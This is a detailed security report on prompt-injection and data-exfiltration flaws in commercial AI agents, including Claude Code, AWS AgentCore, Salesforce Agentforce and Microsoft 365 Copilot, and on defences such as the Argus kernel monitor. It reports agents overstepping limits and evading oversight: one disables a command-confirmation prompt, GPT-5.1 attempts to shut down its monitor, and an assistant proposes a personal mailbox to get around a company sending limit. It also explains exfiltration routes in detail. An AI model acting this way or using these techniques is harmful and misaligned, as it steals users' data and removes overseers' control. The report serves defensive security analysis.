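Coding agents read configuration files that list approved commands, specify which MCP servers to start, or define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points. These files are often in the working folder, where the agent can normally write. Hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit these files can use them to run code without the sandbox's restrictions.

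NVIDIA therefore says that the agent must never change these files, even if the user approves, and that only a person editing them directly should be able to. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in GitHub Copilot that this rule addresses. Planted text got the agent to edit a settings file and turn off the prompt that asked users to confirm commands. The agent then ran the attacker's command without asking.

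Write protection doesn't stop a dangerous file that arrives with the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a developer who downloaded someone else's code to review it would have run a hook that the code's author had written. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

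### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, partly so that the agent would stop to ask permission less often. It restricts processes with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command can change files only in the working folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user adds. It can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each domain against a list and asks the user about new ones. These limits also apply to any programs the command starts.

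In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, and Anthropic's own developers may not be typical users. Fewer prompts could still improve security if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its sandbox would leave even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers and hooks have the user's full access.

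Several settings also decide whether a command stays inside:

- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has told it to stop instead.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try again outside it. The user normally has to approve this, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the second attempt, with no prompt.
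- A user can switch off the file limits and keep the network limits. The documentation warns that a command could then alter files that widen its own access the next time it runs. A project's own settings can't make this change.

An administrator can block the second attempt and require the sandbox for everyone. To put the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside the same boundary, a firm has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

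### The AgentCore sandbox that still looked up domain names

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter runs the agents' code in small virtual machines and offers three network modes. Public mode gives the code access to the internet, and VPC mode connects it to a private network that the customer controls. AWS originally described the third, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

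BeyondTrust found that code in Sandbox mode could still look up any public domain name. Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so the request can carry data out and the reply can carry commands back in. BeyondTrust used this to control the code remotely and copy test files out of Amazon's S3 storage service. The code did not escape the virtual machine, but the network limit failed because it blocked ordinary connections and not DNS lookups.

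Unit 42 found the same weakness independently. The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the weakness to AWS |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a more robust one. Unit 42 sends AWS its own report |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation instead of fixing the weakness |
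| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the route |

AWS had rated the weakness's severity at 7.5 out of 10, but said publicly that the service was "operating as expected". It explained that sandbox mode needed lookups to reach S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. AWS corrected the description but left the weakness in place for about four months. In April, BeyondTrust updated its account to say that data could no longer leave this way.

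AWS's *Resource management* now says Sandbox mode provides "limited external network access to AWS services" and can use S3. AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* also calls the access limited. Both descriptions are more accurate than the original, but neither specifies which lookups the mode permits.

A consultant's test suggests that VPC mode, the alternative AWS recommends, needs extra configuration. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) ran the same checks in all three modes on 26 April, after the fix. Sandbox mode no longer looked up outside domains and, of the addresses he tried, could connect only to S3. VPC mode blocked outside connections but still looked up outside domains until he added Amazon's DNS firewall with a list of permitted domains. Gebala tested one account in one region and didn't try to send data out, but a firm that switched to VPC mode without the firewall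 may still have the weakness it was trying to avoid.

The permissions attached to the code determined how much an attacker could have taken. BeyondTrust found that the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and every password in its secrets store. Unit 42 found that code inside the virtual machine could retrieve the credentials for its role, the arrangement NVIDIA advises against. Customers who trusted the word "sandbox" may have attached more powerful roles than they would have given to code with internet access.

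The code interpreter in Microsoft 365 Copilot has had a flaw. Isolation also failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had planted instructions for the agents.

### Enforcing the user's request in the kernel

An ordinary sandbox applies the same limits whatever the user asked for. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, which adjusts the limits to each request. It uses eBPF, a Linux technology for attaching small checking programs to the kernel without changing the kernel. Argus monitors the agent and every program the agent starts, and it needs no changes to the agent's code.

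1. Argus records the user's request as it arrives from the keyboard or command line. Text from tool results never counts as part of the request.
2. A language model that sees only the request lists the files and network addresses it names, and what the user wants done with each. Software discards anything that the user's own words don't support.
3. Reading files, starting programs and writing in the working folder go ahead immediately. Argus pauses any attempt to send data over the network, change files elsewhere, delete files that existed before the session or interfere with outside programs.
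4. Software compares each paused action with the list and with the organization's standing rules. If neither settles the matter, a second language model judges whether the action fits the request.
5. If the answer is no, Argus stops only the program that attempted the action. The agent sees an error and can try another way. After ten such stops, Argus ends the session.

Argus also tracks secrets. After a program reads a file of passwords or keys, that program and any program it passes data to can send data freely only to addresses the user named. This catches thefts in which one command reads a key and another uploads it.

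To test Argus, Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark of 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, in which agents ran real commands. They ran each case five times and counted an attack as successful if any run succeeded. A successful attack left a trace, such as a particular file, so the score didn't depend on Argus's own alerts.

| Model | Attack success without and with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Tasks completed without and with Argus |
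|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3%, 38.9% | 0% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9%, 27.9% | 4.7% | 100%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1%, 0% | 0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8%, 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus running, according to the published results. This includes attacks that the models refused on their own, and about 45% already failed without Argus. The published improvement for GPT-5.1 is slightly too large because its rate with Argus includes 15 attempts to shut down the monitor, while its rate without Argus leaves them out. Excluding those attempts would lower GPT-5.1's rate with Argus to 44.1%. No attempt to shut down Argus worked on any model.

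Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole credentials. It did much worse when the planted text was in a web page, a file or a search result and the harmful action resembled normal work. In those three groups, 53% to 80% of attacks still succeeded against every model except Opus 4.7. Six further attacks targeted Argus's own rules, and for three of the four models, at least as many of these succeeded with Argus as without it. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they provide no evidence that Argus stops an attacker who has studied it.

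On GPT-5.1, Argus stopped more attacks than CaMeL (61.1% against 54.8%), and the agent completed more tasks with Argus (98.2% against 77.0%). CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in the AgentDojo tests. It may have done worse here because it was designed for agents with separate, labelled tools, while this agent did everything through shell commands.

Kashyap and colleagues call Argus's overhead negligible, but they measured only the time it takes to attach to an agent, which averaged 21.2 milliseconds. They give no figure for the delay when Argus pauses an action and waits for a language model to evaluate it. An agent that often contacts addresses the user didn't name could slow down noticeably. Argus also runs only on Linux and can't follow a task from one independent agent to another. In a SaaS product, the vendor would have to install it, because customers don't control the vendor's kernel.

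### What passes through an intact sandbox

Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only permitted operations, such as writing false content to a file the user asked the agent to edit. NVIDIA's guidance also excludes false or manipulated output.

For a SaaS agent, the larger gap is that the sandbox doesn't cover its business tools, which run on their own servers. When the sales agent sends a message, a kernel-level check would detect at most a connection to an approved service, and a harmful request to that service can look the same as a useful one.

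Claude Cowork's network proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the proxy checked the destination server but not which account would receive the data. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that user's session.

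Anthropic now treats each domain on an allowlist as permission to use every function available there. For the furniture firm, approving its email provider's domain would also let the agent send any message to anyone, unless another control checks the recipient. The logs may not reveal a theft, because they would show only a successful call to an approved service.

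## Blocking the routes by which data leaves: the Salesforce and Microsoft cases

An agent can send data out without calling a tool. When the sales agent finishes a draft, the salesperson's browser turns it into a formatted page, which may contain images and links. Neither checks on tool calls nor a sandbox covers this step. Since June 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers could plant instructions that exploit it to extract data from Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

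### How an answer on screen can leak data

A web address can carry information as well as name a page. If someone searches a shop's website for "desk", the browser may request `shop.example/search?q=desk`, which sends the word "desk" to the shop's server. The server can log the full address even if no such page exists.

Models often write answers in Markdown or HTML, which mark up text for display. An image in such an answer is written as a web address, which the browser requests as soon as the answer appears. Text planted in a lead could get the sales agent to add an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the hotel's prices. The browser would then send the prices to the attacker as soon as the salesperson opened the draft.

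Some programs open links without a click. Slack, a workplace chat service, fetches each linked page to build a preview. The domain-name lookup that comes before a request can also leak data, as it did from Amazon's AgentCore sandbox.

The security company Zenity traces the image method back to 18 June 2023, when Johann Rehberger used it to get data out of a Bing agent.

### Content policies, trusted lists and redaction

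Vendors use three main controls against these leaks.

| Control | Where it acts | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content policy | In the user's browser | Refuses to load images and other content from sites that aren't on the page's list | Links the user clicks, and requests that another server makes |
| Link redaction | In the vendor's software, before the answer appears | Replaces any address that isn't on a trusted list | Addresses the software doesn't recognize, and answers shown in other programs |
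| Data masking | Before the prompt reaches the model | Swaps sensitive values for placeholders | Values that no masking rule covers |

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a list of allowed sources that a website sends to the browser with each page. It can set separate limits for images, scripts and other kinds of content. Before requesting an image, the browser checks the image's address against the list and blocks the request if it doesn't match. The model's output doesn't affect this check, so the policy works just as well even when planted text has fooled the model.

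Redaction acts earlier. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes how Salesforce replaces every address in Agentforce's chat window that isn't on the customer's list of Trusted URLs with a fixed placeholder. This covers images, links and addresses inside page styling, and it stops an attacker from drawing a false login screen over the chat, because the screen would have to load content from the attacker's site. Redaction also removes fraudulent links that a user might click, which a content policy on images would not do.

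Blocking links to unlisted domains also removes useful ones. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned administrators to list every outside domain their agents needed or face disruption. Each domain added weakens the control a little. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives the example of trusting Google Docs, which a firm needs to do if its agent will link to files on Google Drive. But anyone with a Google account can publish a document there. PromptArmor advises against broad patterns that cover sites where strangers can post content, and recommends blocking images from a trusted domain unless the firm needs them.

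Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, lets customers either remove untrusted addresses or only record them for review. Recording may be enough for a link, since someone might examine it before anyone clicks. But the browser will have requested an image before a reviewer sees the record, so recording can't prevent a leak through an image. Even the removal setting leaves addresses visible if Glean rates them as low severity.

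Masking limits what a leak can contain. Salesforce can mask names, email addresses, card numbers and company names by their pattern, and other fields by labels the customer has given them. The patterns don't cover prices or deal sizes, so the furniture firm would have to label those fields itself. Masking them would also disable any feature that needs the model to read the real prices.

### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on the trusted list

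Researchers have twice published chains of weaknesses that began with Web-to-Lead, the Salesforce feature behind public forms like the furniture firm's.

| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 25 September 2025 | 24 September 2026 |
| Entry point | A public lead form | A public lead form |
| Control present | A content policy | Trusted URLs redaction |
| Why it failed | The policy still trusted an expired domain | The check mishandled some addresses, and data left through domain-name lookups |
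| Fix | Salesforce recovered the domain, corrected the policy and enforced Trusted URLs | Salesforce repaired the redaction, then added sender names and user approval to Slack posts |
| Known exploitation | None reported | None reported |

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found the ForcedLeak vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce. According to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), one field in the lead form accepts up to 42,000 characters, which leaves ample room for an attacker's instructions. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent followed those instructions, looked up other leads' details and placed them in an image address.

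Salesforce's content policy should have blocked the image, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, as Willison (2025) explains. The researchers registered the domain, which cost $5 according to BeyondMachines, and the lead data appeared in their server's logs. The browser had enforced the policy exactly as written. The fault was an outdated entry in the list of allowed domains, which no test of the model or the browser would have revealed.

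Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce closed the specific route Noma had used by recovering the domain. On 8 September, it also began to enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and its Einstein AI services, to prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). Every customer therefore had the new control more than two weeks before Noma published its findings.

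A customer's own list can become outdated in the same way. If the furniture firm trusts the website of a trade fair and the organizers later abandon the domain, whoever buys it will control an address the firm still trusts. The firm could reduce this risk by giving each entry an owner and an expiry date, so that an address drops off the list unless someone renews it.

### SalesBleed: getting past the redaction

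Trusted URLs did not end these leaks. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had found similar leaks through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches. OECD's monitor classed the flaws as exploited in practice, but its summary describes a discovery by researchers, so the classification is weak evidence that anyone stole data.

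Zenity published SalesBleed five months later. The instructions were again stored in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. This time, redaction was supposed to remove any external URL from the answer, but Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the check mishandled certain URL formats. The agent could then read the tables of leads and customer accounts, put company names, deal sizes and email addresses into an image URL, and return it to the browser. Poireault adds that the data left through domain-name lookups.

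This kind of redaction depends on the redaction software and the browser parsing text the same way. If the browser recognizes an address that the redaction software misses, the address isn't removed. A vendor can fix each mismatch that researchers find, but can't easily prove that none remain. If an agent doesn't need outside images, it is safer for the display software never to load them, because that doesn't depend on recognizing the malicious ones.

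Antipov writes that Agentforce could also show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content when the request had already gone out. A salesperson who saw that message would reasonably conclude that the control had worked and would have no reason to report anything.

Data could also leave through Slack. When a message contained a suitable link, Slack fetched a preview, and the request carried the data out. Redaction in Salesforce's own chat window is little evidence of how another company's program will handle text. PromptArmor limits its favourable analysis of redaction to that window for much the same reason.

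The remaining weakness concerned false messages rather than stolen data. Agentforce's standard action for replying to a Slack thread could post without asking the user or clearly showing who had started the message. An outsider could therefore fill in a form and get the firm's own agent to post a phishing message. A year earlier, in an August 2025 entry in its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce had announced human confirmation for agent actions as a defence against prompt injection. It said the measure applied to all standard actions, but the eight it named, such as password resets and order cancellations, did not include the Slack reply.

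Zenity reported its findings on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the redaction on 18 August, and Zenity confirmed this the next day. On 20 August Zenity confirmed that Slack posts now identified the person behind them. The requirement for user approval took longer, and Zenity confirmed the complete set of fixes on 21 September. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, notes that SalesBleed has no CVE number, the identifier public databases give to a software flaw, and found no sign of real attacks in the published material.

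Such a fix closes the known leak but leaves the malicious lead in the customer database. The agent reads the planted text whenever someone asks about that lead, so the attack could work again if a future feature opens another leak. A firm that wants to remove the risk also has to search its old leads.

The agent's permissions determined how much data an attacker could have taken. The agent in Zenity's tests could query accounts as well as leads, and Zenity said in Poireault's article that an attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach. An agent restricted to new leads could have leaked only those, whichever route the attacker used.

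### EchoLeak and SearchLeak: requests through Microsoft

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses an employee's email, files and chats to answer their questions. It searches for items that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Those items can include unread email from strangers.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
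| Disclosed | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Entry point | An email | A link to microsoft.com, which the user clicks | An email |
| Control present | A content policy | Cleaning of the answer, and a content policy | Injection filters, and a sandbox for code |
| Why it failed | The policy trusted a Microsoft domain that could pass the request on | An image loaded before the cleaning had finished, and Bing passed the request on | The filters missed the planted text, Microsoft services passed on two kinds of request, and the sandbox let code reach the internet |
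| Fix | On Microsoft's servers, in May 2025 | On Microsoft's servers, by mid-June 2026 | On Microsoft's servers, between 17 September and 15 November 2026 |
| Known exploitation | None | None reported | None known to the researchers |

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker sent an email with planted instructions, and Copilot followed them when a later question caused it to retrieve the email. Copilot could then send out anything in its context. Microsoft's content policy didn't stop the leak, because the browser contacted a Microsoft domain that the policy trusted. The vulnerability's severity is 9.3 out of 10, according to techwormom.pages.dev. *Security researchers found a zero click vulnerability in microsoft 365 copilot*, on techyes.pages.dev, reports that nobody had exploited it outside research.

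Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability ever discovered. Zenity's history of the subject dates the idea earlier, to the 2024 Black Hat conference, where its technology chief, Michael Bargury, showed that planted text could make Copilot steal data and deceive users. Both companies have an interest in having been first. It matters more to Microsoft's customers that the company had at least ten months' notice of the general problem before EchoLeak became public.

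SearchLeak, which the data security company Varonis disclosed a year later, did need one click. The victim followed a link to a real microsoft.com address, and Copilot's search page treated text in the link as a request from the user. The attack used no outside document or email, so a filter that screened only retrieved content would have had nothing to inspect. Phishing filters were also unlikely to flag a link to a Microsoft address, as The Next Web pointed out. In *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), Varonis lists emails, meeting details and one-time sign-in codes among the data at risk.

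Two controls on the answer then failed one after the other, while the victim saw only that Copilot was thinking. Microsoft cleaned the answer before showing its final form, but the browser could request an image before the cleaning finished. The content policy should still have blocked a request to an unknown server, but the browser sent the request to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image service then fetched the attacker's address. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* explains that the policy had no effect because this second request came from Microsoft's own systems.

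Security engineers call the flaw in Bing server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to make a request on an outsider's behalf. Bing was another confused deputy. Like Hardy's compiler, it had a permission the attacker lacked, because it was on the content policy's list, and it used that permission for whoever had written the address.

Published severity ratings for SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) differ. Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributes the difference to the click, which Microsoft counted as a mitigating factor and the database did not. TechRadar reported a rating of 10 out of 10. These scores are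 a poor basis for ranking the cases, since a single judgement about user behaviour can change a score by a full point.

### ReLeak: three exits from one email

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team studied Copilot again the following summer. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three separate ways to extract data without a click. Each began when Copilot retrieved an unread email while answering an ordinary question, and each time the email got past Microsoft's filters for planted instructions.

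The following details come from Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

| Exit | How the data left | Identifier | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | Bing fetched an address that contained the data | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Link in a generated file | Microsoft's background processing opened the link | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
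| Code interpreter | Code in the sandbox contacted an outside server directly | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The route that leaks data through an image resembles the one in SearchLeak. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) describes how the browser loads an image and the data travels to the attacker through Bing. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, and Cato sent its first ReLeak report on 29 July. The fault in Bing may have been different, but Bing was again passing Copilot's data to outsiders within weeks of the fix.

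Leaks through saved files are harder to foresee because nobody has to open the file. Copilot can write Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Planted text made it save a file containing a link with confidential data in the address, and Microsoft's own software followed the link when it processed the file. A content policy couldn't have prevented this, because it restricts only the user's browser, and the request didn't come from a browser. Redacting the on-screen answer would also have missed a link inside a saved file.

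Copilot's code interpreter runs Python in a sandbox that should have no outside connection. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) tells developers that this documented block did not hold. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. AgentCore's sandbox had also not matched its description, so a buyer has good reason to test a vendor's claim of "no network access" before giving the code anything confidential.

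### Why closing one exit has not been enough

The five disclosures involve different bugs, but a few failures recur. The most common is a trusted service that passes requests along, as Bing, Microsoft's file processing and Slack's previews all did. A list of trusted domains restricts where the browser may connect, but not what the service at the other end does next. Claude Cowork's proxy had the same gap when it allowed uploads to Anthropic's servers without checking whose account would receive the files.

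Information-flow labels would not automatically block the relay through Bing either. Software could treat displaying an image as sending a message to the image's server, and require that server to be a permitted reader of any data in the image's address. That would have stopped ForcedLeak if the permitted readers did not include the expired domain. But a firm would probably count Microsoft as a permitted reader of documents it already stores with Microsoft, so a request to Bing would pass. The relay has to check the final destination or refuse to fetch addresses that come from an agent's answer.

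Checks can also finish too late. In SearchLeak the image loaded before the cleaning ended, and in SalesBleed the block notice appeared after the data had left. A vendor can avoid this only by holding back every part of an answer that could cause a request until the checks are complete. Users like to watch an answer appear as the model writes it, so this delay makes the product feel slower.

New features keep creating ways for data to leak. Faisal relates Cato's observation that rendering images, writing files and running code each gave Copilot another one. The Slack connection did the same for Agentforce. A vendor therefore needs to repeat its leak tests whenever the agent gains an ability, even one that looks harmless, such as saving a spreadsheet.

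Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak, and blamed Copilot's inability to tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. If David C is right that this weakness may never have a complete fix, Microsoft could not have repaired it in a year, but it could block the routes by which data leaves. The criticism is stronger when applied to Bing, because stopping a server from fetching arbitrary addresses on request is an ordinary software problem with known remedies that don't depend on advances in language models.

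### What the vendors can say in reply

Microsoft and Salesforce repaired all of these flaws, mostly without involving customers. Microsoft says in its advisory on ReLeak that customers don't need to do anything, because the fixes are on its servers. Salesforce's enforcement of Trusted URLs required administrators to list the addresses their agents needed, but not to install anything.

The choice of cases also makes the two companies look worse than the evidence supports. Noma, Zenity, Capsule, Varonis and Cato all sell security products, and they get more attention for finding a leak in software that thousands of potential customers use than for finding one in an obscure service. They publish the attacks that work, and nobody knows how many others the content policies and redaction blocked, so the disclosures can't show how often these controls fail or whether a smaller vendor's agent is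 any safer. PromptArmor, which also sells security, calls redaction "a powerful defense" within the limits it describes.

Customers did remain exposed while the repairs were under way, and they couldn't know it. The times from report to repair, for the cases with published dates, were:

| Flaw | Days from report to repair |
|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, until Salesforce enforced Trusted URLs | 42 |
| SalesBleed, until Salesforce fixed the redaction | 78 |
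| ReLeak, code interpreter | 28 to 50 |
| ReLeak, image through Bing | 87 to 109 |

The figures for ReLeak are ranges because Cato sent its reports over three weeks. Microsoft sensibly fixed the critical flaw first. Secrecy during these periods protects customers from copycat attacks, but it also prevents them from deciding whether to switch off the affected feature.

The absence of known attacks is harder to interpret. Cato says it knows of no affected customers, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports that anyone had exploited SearchLeak. Both statements are probably accurate, and they fit the wider record, in which researchers' demonstrations far outnumber confirmed thefts. But a theft could go unnoticed, because the victim sees a normal answer and the firm's network records show a connection to Microsoft or Slack.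 ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image service and to reconsider which data each employee's Copilot can reach. Microsoft can search for past misuse better than any customer can, since the requests that Bing forwarded went through Microsoft's servers.

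## Who sets the controls, and what human approval adds

The furniture firm can set only some of these controls. A model developer trains the model behind the firm's sales agent, and a SaaS vendor builds the harness, filters and sandbox. The firm's administrator chooses among the vendor's settings, and any employee with access to the agent-building tools may create more agents.

### Who is responsible for what

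The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of large AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility. Model developers train models to resist prompt injection. Deployers supply sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and logs. Users decide how much access to grant, and the possible damage grows with that access. In SaaS, it is unclear whether the "deployer" is the vendor that serves the agent to customers or the firm that gives it to its staff.

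The table shows a typical division for the kinds of product described so far. Details differ between vendors.

| Control | Who can switch it on or set it | Who can see whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance trained into the model | The model developer, though the vendor usually picks the model | The developer, outside testers, and a vendor that runs its own tests |
| Filters on incoming content | The vendor, sometimes with thresholds the administrator sets | The vendor, and the administrator if the product reports what it blocked |
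| Tools and their arguments | The vendor supplies them, and the administrator or the agent's builder selects them | The administrator, if the logs show each tool call |
| Access to records | The administrator | The administrator |
| Sandbox | The vendor, though the administrator may choose its network mode and permissions | The vendor, and a customer who tests it from inside |
| Limits on links and images | The vendor, with a list of trusted addresses that the administrator keeps | Mostly the vendor |
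| Human approval | The vendor supplies the prompt, and the administrator or builder decides when it appears | The employee who answers, and the administrator if the product logs the answers |

An administrator can therefore set a control correctly and have no way to tell that it is failing. For example, Salesforce's customers could maintain their trusted-address lists carefully without knowing that the redaction software mishandled some addresses.

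An administrator may also not know about every agent that employees have built. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that operators keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that aren't on it.

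A vendor can also change a default after the customer has bought the product. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), administrators can fix a default for the whole organization or turn auto mode off, and nothing changed for teams whose administrator had already chosen a setting. Users with no setting got an in-product notice. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on three plans and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

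### What a network gateway misses

Many companies send their staff's internet traffic through a gateway, which inspects it and can block it. If the furniture firm ran the sales agent on its own servers, a gateway could inspect each request to the model and to outside tools. But when the agent runs inside the vendor's service, the model, the customer records and the tools exchange data there, so the firm's gateway can inspect at most the salesperson's question and the agent's answer. If a new lead starts the agent automatically, the gateway may have nothing to inspect.

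The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) applies this argument to agents inside Salesforce, Slack and Microsoft 365. The article is unsigned and seems to promote a different kind of security product, but its account of the network is sound. It also points out that attackers can target a gateway. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into packages of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for AI traffic. The packages were available for about forty minutes, and the security company CloudSEK later estimated that more than 2,500 organizations were exposed.

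The firm therefore depends on the vendor's logs. To investigate an attack, it needs to know who made the request, which tool the agent called, with what arguments, and what the agent had read before the call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping human-readable records of the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved. They also say that agents should have no write access to logs, and that a person should approve any request to delete them.

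Such logs are hard to use. The six agencies acknowledge that the logs can be very large and repetitive, and that some tools operate outside the part of the system the operator monitors. The Frontier Model Forum adds that closer monitoring can intrude on users' privacy and lists this as an open problem.

### The dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions

In February 2026, a disagreement between LayerX and Anthropic over Claude Desktop Extensions showed how unclear the division of responsibility can be. These extensions are packaged MCP servers that users install with one click. They run on the user's computer without a sandbox and with the user's full access.

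LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which researchers placed instructions in a Google Calendar event. When the user asked Claude to check recent events and deal with them, Claude passed the instructions to an extension that could run commands, which then ran the researchers' code on the computer. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. It argued that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs code unless the user has given informed consent at least once, and that nothing in Claude enforced this.

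Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic described the feature as a local development tool, in which users choose the MCP servers and grant their permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and that users should be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that AI companies encourage people to give their tools deep access but don't consider themselves responsible for the results. He called for a shared responsibility model that defines who secures each layer.

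Anthropic is right that the user had to make some risky choices, and LayerX assigned the score of 10 itself. But a user who approves a calendar tool and separately approves a tool for running commands has not knowingly allowed anyone who can send an invitation to run commands. Anthropic also later reported that 62% of users of Claude Code, a different product, had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If users of Desktop Extensions behave similarly, a threat model that excludes people who waive prompts leaves out a large share of users.

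LayerX advised against using MCP connectors on any system where security matters. Following this advice would rule out many of the agents businesses now buy, so most firms will instead have to decide which combinations of tools to allow.

### What the approver is shown

When the harness passes a tool call to a person for approval, their decision can only be as good as the information it shows them. *Radio With No Radar* describes an employee who asked an assistant to send a mass email. The official system blocked it because it had too many recipients, so the assistant offered to send the messages from the employee's personal mailbox. The employee approved without realizing that this would bypass the company's limit.

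*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Planted text gets the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look correct.

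They divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
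| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

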